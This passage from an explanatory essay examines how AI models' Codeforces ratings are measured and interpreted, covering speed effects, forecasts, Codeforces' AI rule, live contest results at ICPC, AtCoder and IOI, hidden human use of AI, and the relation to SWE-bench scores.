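The floor in Div. 1 probably causes much of this instability. In one Div. 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and the two ratings differed by 1,348 points. In an average of eight contests, that one problem moves the result by about 169 points. If the variation is independent between contests, testing on 54 contests instead of eight would reduce the variation in the average by a factor of about 2.6.

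### Whether a 2727 rating requires solving 2727-rated problems

When OpenAI announced o3's rating of 2727, it published little about its method. The next day, Codeforces user raoxj (2024) argued in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* that a fast model could reach 2727 without solving problems of that difficulty. People usually solve the hardest problems they can late in a contest, when those problems have lost much of their point value. A model that solves easier problems immediately collects nearly all their points.

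For eight recent contests, raoxj found the score of the person whose performance was closest to 2727, then calculated how far through the problems a model would have to get to match that score. raoxj assumed that the model would solve problems in order of difficulty, each within the first minute and on the first attempt. In the Div. 1 contest of Round 980, for example, the model would need to solve every problem up to one rated 1700 and have a 69% chance of solving the next, rated 2400.

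A person rated 2727 would solve that 2400-rated problem about 87% of the time. By the same formula, a person with only a 69% chance of solving it would be rated about 2540. The table lists ratings calculated this way, rounded to the nearest ten, for the seven contests whose problems had ratings.

| Contest | Rating of hardest problem needed | Chance required | Rating that gives this chance |
|---|---|---|---|
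| Round 990 (Div. 1) | 2100 | 83% | 2370 |
| Round 980 (Div. 1) | 2400 | 69% | 2540 |
| Round 975 (Div. 1) | 2200 | 75% | 2390 |
| Round 989 (Div. 1 + 2) | 2500 | 50% | 2500 |
| CodeTon Round 9 (Div. 1 + 2) | 2200 | 72% | 2360 |
| Round 985 (Div. 1 + 2) | 2500 | 43% | 2450 |
| Global Round 27 (Div. 1 + 2) | 2500 | 30% | 2350 |

The average is about 2420, so under these assumptions speed is worth roughly 300 points, at the top of the range that Zheng, Cheng and colleagues later estimated. Adding one failed attempt per problem raised the required chances but did not change which problems the model needed to solve.

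raoxj was right that a performance of 2727 doesn't by itself show that a model can solve 2700-rated problems. NVIDIA's larger model, which got 2673 for solving two problems, is a real example. But OpenAI's paper, published two months later, shows that o3 was not such a case. OpenAI had not credited it with instant solutions, and o3 solved eight of the 11 problems rated from 2700 to 2900 in its test. A contestant rated 2724 would be expected to solve about four. o3 had ten submissions per problem and a scoring function to choose them, however, and on two of the eight problems fewer than 2% of its programs were correct.

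Besides checking that its method recovers people's known ratings, OpenAI compared the method with a simpler prediction based on the share of problems each person solved. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that the two gave similar values. This comparison is more relevant to raoxj's argument, because the share of problems solved doesn't depend on speed. Both checks used people, though, and people tend to solve the easier problems, whereas o3 failed a problem rated 2000 and solved one rated 3400.

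## Forecasts, live contests and practical programming

After o3 reached a rating of 2727, people began to ask when a model would overtake the best human contestants. Few forecasters used Codeforces ratings in their answers. Those who did mostly focused on first place or a rating near 4000, not on when a model would reach Grandmaster (2400) or Legendary Grandmaster (3000).

### Forecasts in ratings and ranks

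The best-known prediction came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a talk at the University of Tokyo on 3 February 2025. He said that OpenAI's first reasoning model had ranked around millionth in the world, a later one in the top 10,000, and o3 175th. He added that an internal model was then at about 50th and that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year". The remark comes from video clips of the talk. The university's account, *Dialogue at UTokyo GlobE #14* (2025), confirms the date and the speaker but does not include the remark.

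No AI system seems to have reached first place on Codeforces by Altman's deadline, at least in public. The best result Li, Sun and colleagues listed for earlier systems in *GrandCode* (April 2026) was eighth place, by Gemini 3 Deep Think.

Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, were also too optimistic. The market *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* set a deadline of 31 December 2025 and required a laboratory to announce and verify a rating above 3985, the highest human rating a year earlier. The odds were 69% in January 2025, when people had bet only 72 units of play money, and fell to 42% by the end of that month. They were back at 68% in April and down to 25% in July.

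A second market, Manifold's *Top score on codeforces by an AI model*, divided the possible scores at the end of 2025 into bands. In April 2025, traders gave a 69% chance to a score of 4000 or above and 87% to one above 3500. Deep Think's 3455, which Google announced several weeks after the deadline, would have fallen in a band that traders gave an 8% chance. Even DeepSeek's 3471, from September 2026, is below 3500. Traders may have extrapolated from o3's jump without considering how hard such ratings are to reach in simulated contests.

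Forecasters did better on a more modest question, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024). On the site Metaculus, 489 forecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the question resolved No. Codeforces restricted AI in September 2024, so a model couldn't have won legitimately in the last three and a half months of the year.

The same restriction distorts Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?*, which asks what percentage of Codeforces users an automated agent will outrank, using at most $80 of resources per contest. In June 2025, its creator decided that a year would resolve to 0% if no such agent could be found on Codeforces. The odds therefore depend on whether anyone enters an agent as well as on how good it would be.

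The blog post *I updated my timelines* repeats a personal forecast from about March 2025 for when an AI would reach a rating of 4000 on Codeforces, with a 10% chance within nine months, 50% within two and a half years and 90% within eleven and a half. After OpenAI's result at a university contest that September, its author treated the milestone as more or less reached. That is generous, because the contest had no ratings and 4000 is very hard to reach.

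In a Codeforces discussion that jonathanirvings started about the same result, one user offered to bet $100 that within a year an AI would beat tourist in three of ten Div. 1 contests. By the rating formula, even a contestant rated about 147 points below tourist would be expected to do this.

### The Codeforces rule and GrandCode

*Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (MikeMirzayanov, 2024) bans contestants in rated rounds from giving an AI system all or part of a problem statement to get a solution, and from asking it to fix a rejected program. They may use it to translate the statement and to complete minor pieces of code. The rule covers people who take part out of competition and, as published, also applies to an unrated round if it is included in the round's announcement. Contestants may still use AI for practice.

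A laboratory therefore can't normally earn an official rating for a model by entering contests. In December 2024 the user di_z had complained that nobody outside OpenAI could check o3's rating of 2727. di_z suggested that Codeforces create special accounts that would let AI systems compete without affecting human ratings, and that OpenAI publish a screen recording of each contest.

GrandCode, a system that the DeepReinforce team built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 model, entered three live rounds in March 2026 against the site's rule. Li, Sun and colleagues report that it came first in all of them. They give two scores for each round:

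| Round | Division | Date | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1087 | Div. 2 | 21 March | 9,269 | 8,334 |
| 1088 | Div. 1 + 2 | 28 March | 16,511 | 15,008 |
| 1089 | Div. 2 | 29 March | 11,596 | 9,506 |

The higher score credits each solution at the time the system finished it and leaves out some penalties for failed attempts. Li, Sun and colleagues consider these penalties small because no problem took more than four attempts. The lower score is for the full set of solutions on a single account, and the reported first places are based on it.

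They conclude that AI now surpasses the strongest human programmers at contests. Most of the support comes from Round 1088, the only one of the three rounds open to rated contestants of every level. Winning a Div. 2 round shows speed and reliability, but the official field is limited to contestants rated up to 2100. One combined round is a small sample, and three first places are not enough to determine a rating.

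### Live contests elsewhere

Other organisers have let AI systems attempt their problems during the contest. The results are easier to interpret because the human competitors are strong and the conditions are public.

| Contest | AI system | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
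| AtCoder World Tour Finals (algorithms), July 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
| IOI, August 2026 | NVIDIA | 535.4 points | 498.27 points |

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three compete for five hours. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed eighth of 139 teams, with nine problems solved (ICPC, 2025). OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), said that the company's system solved 11 problems on its first submission and the hardest on its ninth. The system had the same PDF and the same five hours as the teams, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

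Google's system started ten minutes late and solved eight problems within 45 minutes. It solved ten in total, including one that no university team solved, about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, calculate that it would have placed second. They add that ICPC confirmed the solutions but did not validate the system or how Google ran it. Codeforces users had the same doubt about OpenAI's system and asked how many programs it had generated and how the organisers had overseen it.

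GPT-5 produced 11 of OpenAI's 12 solutions, and an experimental model solved the last problem. On LiveCodeBench Pro, with one attempt per problem, GPT-5 was rated only 2176. A user in that discussion complained that the public version had failed for more than 40 minutes on the first problem of a Div. 1 round. OpenAI's ICPC system was an ensemble that used far more computing power than a subscriber gets, so its result doesn't contradict the lower rating.

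The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan feature 12 of the world's best contestants. OpenAI sponsored the 2026 event, where its system competed in an exhibition match. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system solved three of the five problems as quickly as expected, then made several failed attempts at the other two. It solved one of these after about three hours and the other near the end. No human solved the problem it finished last, or one of the three it solved quickly. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev said that the model was comparable to GPT-5.6, had no internet access and ran inside a small program that let it use more computing power. He also said that OpenAI's systems couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

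The company's system also won the heuristic division, in which contestants look for the best approximate answer to an open-ended task. A year earlier it had finished second, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) concludes that people have probably had their last realistic chance of beating the top models at such contests.

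The point totals show how decisive the algorithm win was, which a performance rating calculated from the placing would hide.

NVIDIA's result at the IOI was closer. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a run made during the contest, before the problems became public. The system had the same time limits as the contestants, no internet access and the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. In each of the first four rounds, the system wrote 200 programs per problem, submitted ten and used the scores to improve its next attempts. In the fifth, it wrote 1,000 per problem and again submitted ten. It used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips at once.

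The winning margin was 37 points out of 600. Five later runs with a simpler version of the procedure averaged 521.72 but ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one fell just short of the top human score of 498.27. The procedure made a large difference on the 2025 problems, where an earlier version of the model scored 304 with one program per problem and 502 with the full five rounds.

Models still perform unevenly when they get only one answer per problem. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 this way on IOI tasks, at medium reasoning effort. The model's standing against the contestants changed sharply from task to task, while the average contestant's score varied little.

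### Hidden AI use and the human ratings

A model's Codeforces rating depends on the ratings of the people it is compared with, and some of those people now use AI secretly. Um_nik, who coordinates rounds for the site, wrote that there is no way to prevent this completely in online contests, and that the rules don't require authors to write problems that AI can't solve.

Suppose 1,000 people rated 2000 enter a contest, and a model tested on the same problems afterwards comes tenth, which gives it a rating of about 2798. If 40 of those people had used AI and finished above the model, the same performance would have put it 50th, with a rating of about 2512, which is 286 points lower.

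The 40 accounts also hold down honest contestants' ratings. In the same field, someone rated 2400 gains about 104 points for finishing tenth, but only about 29 if those accounts push them down to 50th. Over many contests, honest contestants' ratings fall below their skill level, and a model that finishes level with them gets a lower rating too.

Contestants' use of AI can also make a model's rating too high. Someone who uses AI in only some rounds has a rating above their unaided ability, so a model gets too much credit for beating them in a round where they don't use it. Once an account that always uses AI has risen to its proper level, losing to it lowers a model's rating only a little. The largest distortions come from accounts whose ratings haven't caught up with their new results.

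This affects recent ratings more than old ones. OpenAI tested o3 on contests that ended in August 2024, when public models were too weak to help a strong contestant much. Google DeepMind and DeepSeek used contests from 2025, when anyone could use a model rated far above most contestants.

There is little evidence on the scale of the problem. In *Goodbye 2025*, ink65536 (2026) reported that their rank improved from 3141 to 3017 when Codeforces removed some accounts after Good Bye 2025, a round at the end of that year. ink65536 inferred that the site had removed 124 cheaters, or about 4% of the top 3,000. This estimate is based on one rank change in one round. It assumes that every removed account had used AI, though some may have broken other rules, and it excludes the accounts that Codeforces missed.

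Some contestants think cheating with AI is worse near the top. DNR described a Div. 1 round in which AI had solved at least seven problems, enough for fourth place or better if someone had copied in the statements quickly. DNR also wrote that AI users had finished above tourist in the two latest Div. 1 rounds. One reply said that over a fifth of the top 100 in Div. 1 were cheaters even after removals, but gave no count. Another advised waiting, since Codeforces had not finished removing accounts from the round. If DNR is right, public models were already doing well in live Div. 1 contests, a test that laboratories can't openly run themselves.

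AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (July 2026) instead raised the possibility of splitting its long heuristic contests into a human-only division and one that allows AI. That would give AI users a legitimate place to compete, but AtCoder would still have to police the human-only division.

### Contest ratings and software engineering

Contest problems are short and completely specified, and the solution is usually a single small program, whereas most professional programming involves changing a large existing program. SWE-bench Verified, a common test of this kind of work, gives a model problems that users reported in open-source projects and checks its changes with the projects' tests.

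OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports both measures for four models. The last row of the table combines Google DeepMind's Codeforces rating for Claude Opus 4.6 with the SWE-bench score that Anthropic reported in February 2026.

| Model | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 33.2% |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 41.3% |
| o1 | 1673 | 48.9% |
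| o3 | 2724 | 71.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2352 | 80.8% |

Among OpenAI's models, SWE-bench scores rise by roughly one percentage point for every 50 points of Codeforces rating. On that pattern, Claude Opus 4.6, rated 2352, should score about 64% on SWE-bench, but it scored 17 percentage points higher. It also beat o3 by nine percentage points, despite a rating 372 points lower.

Part of the discrepancy probably comes from the rating procedure. Google DeepMind gave Claude one attempt per problem, while o3 had ten. When Zheng, Cheng and colleagues gave o4-mini ten attempts instead of one, its rating rose by 541 points. The same gain would put Claude at 2893, where the OpenAI pattern predicts a SWE-bench score of about 75%. The remaining gap of five or six points could easily come from differences in the software each company built around its model for SWE-bench.

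On one reading, contest ratings and practical skill both reflect a general ability to reason about programs, and the exceptions come mostly from differences in testing. Lin and Cheng argue for this view, saying that contests, like engineering and science, require understanding a complex problem, planning several steps and carrying out the plan without mistakes. Traders on Manifold also seemed to expect a link, giving a 92% chance that industry would be using "entry level" AI programmers within five years of a model becoming superhuman on a contest benchmark.

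The other reading is that a laboratory can train contest skill separately, so a rating partly measures how much effort went into contests. NVIDIA's smaller model supports this. It uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, and its share of LiveCodeBench Pro problems solved on the first attempt rose from 17.6% to 71.6% after training on contest problems. That put it ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose solutions it had learned from. Contests suit this kind of training because a computer can check every answer. *I updated my timelines* makes a similar point about rewards, and its author decided after the ICPC result that contest programming needs less general intelligence than they had thought.

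The OpenAI models can't show whether getting better at contests also improves practical programming, because each new one improved in many ways at once. NVIDIA's are more useful, since contest training is the main difference between the original and specialised versions. Ficek and colleagues tested the models only on contest problems, and they warn that their findings may not generalise beyond competitive programming. They plan to release the trained models, so anyone with enough hardware could compare both versions on SWE-bench, which tests practical programming.
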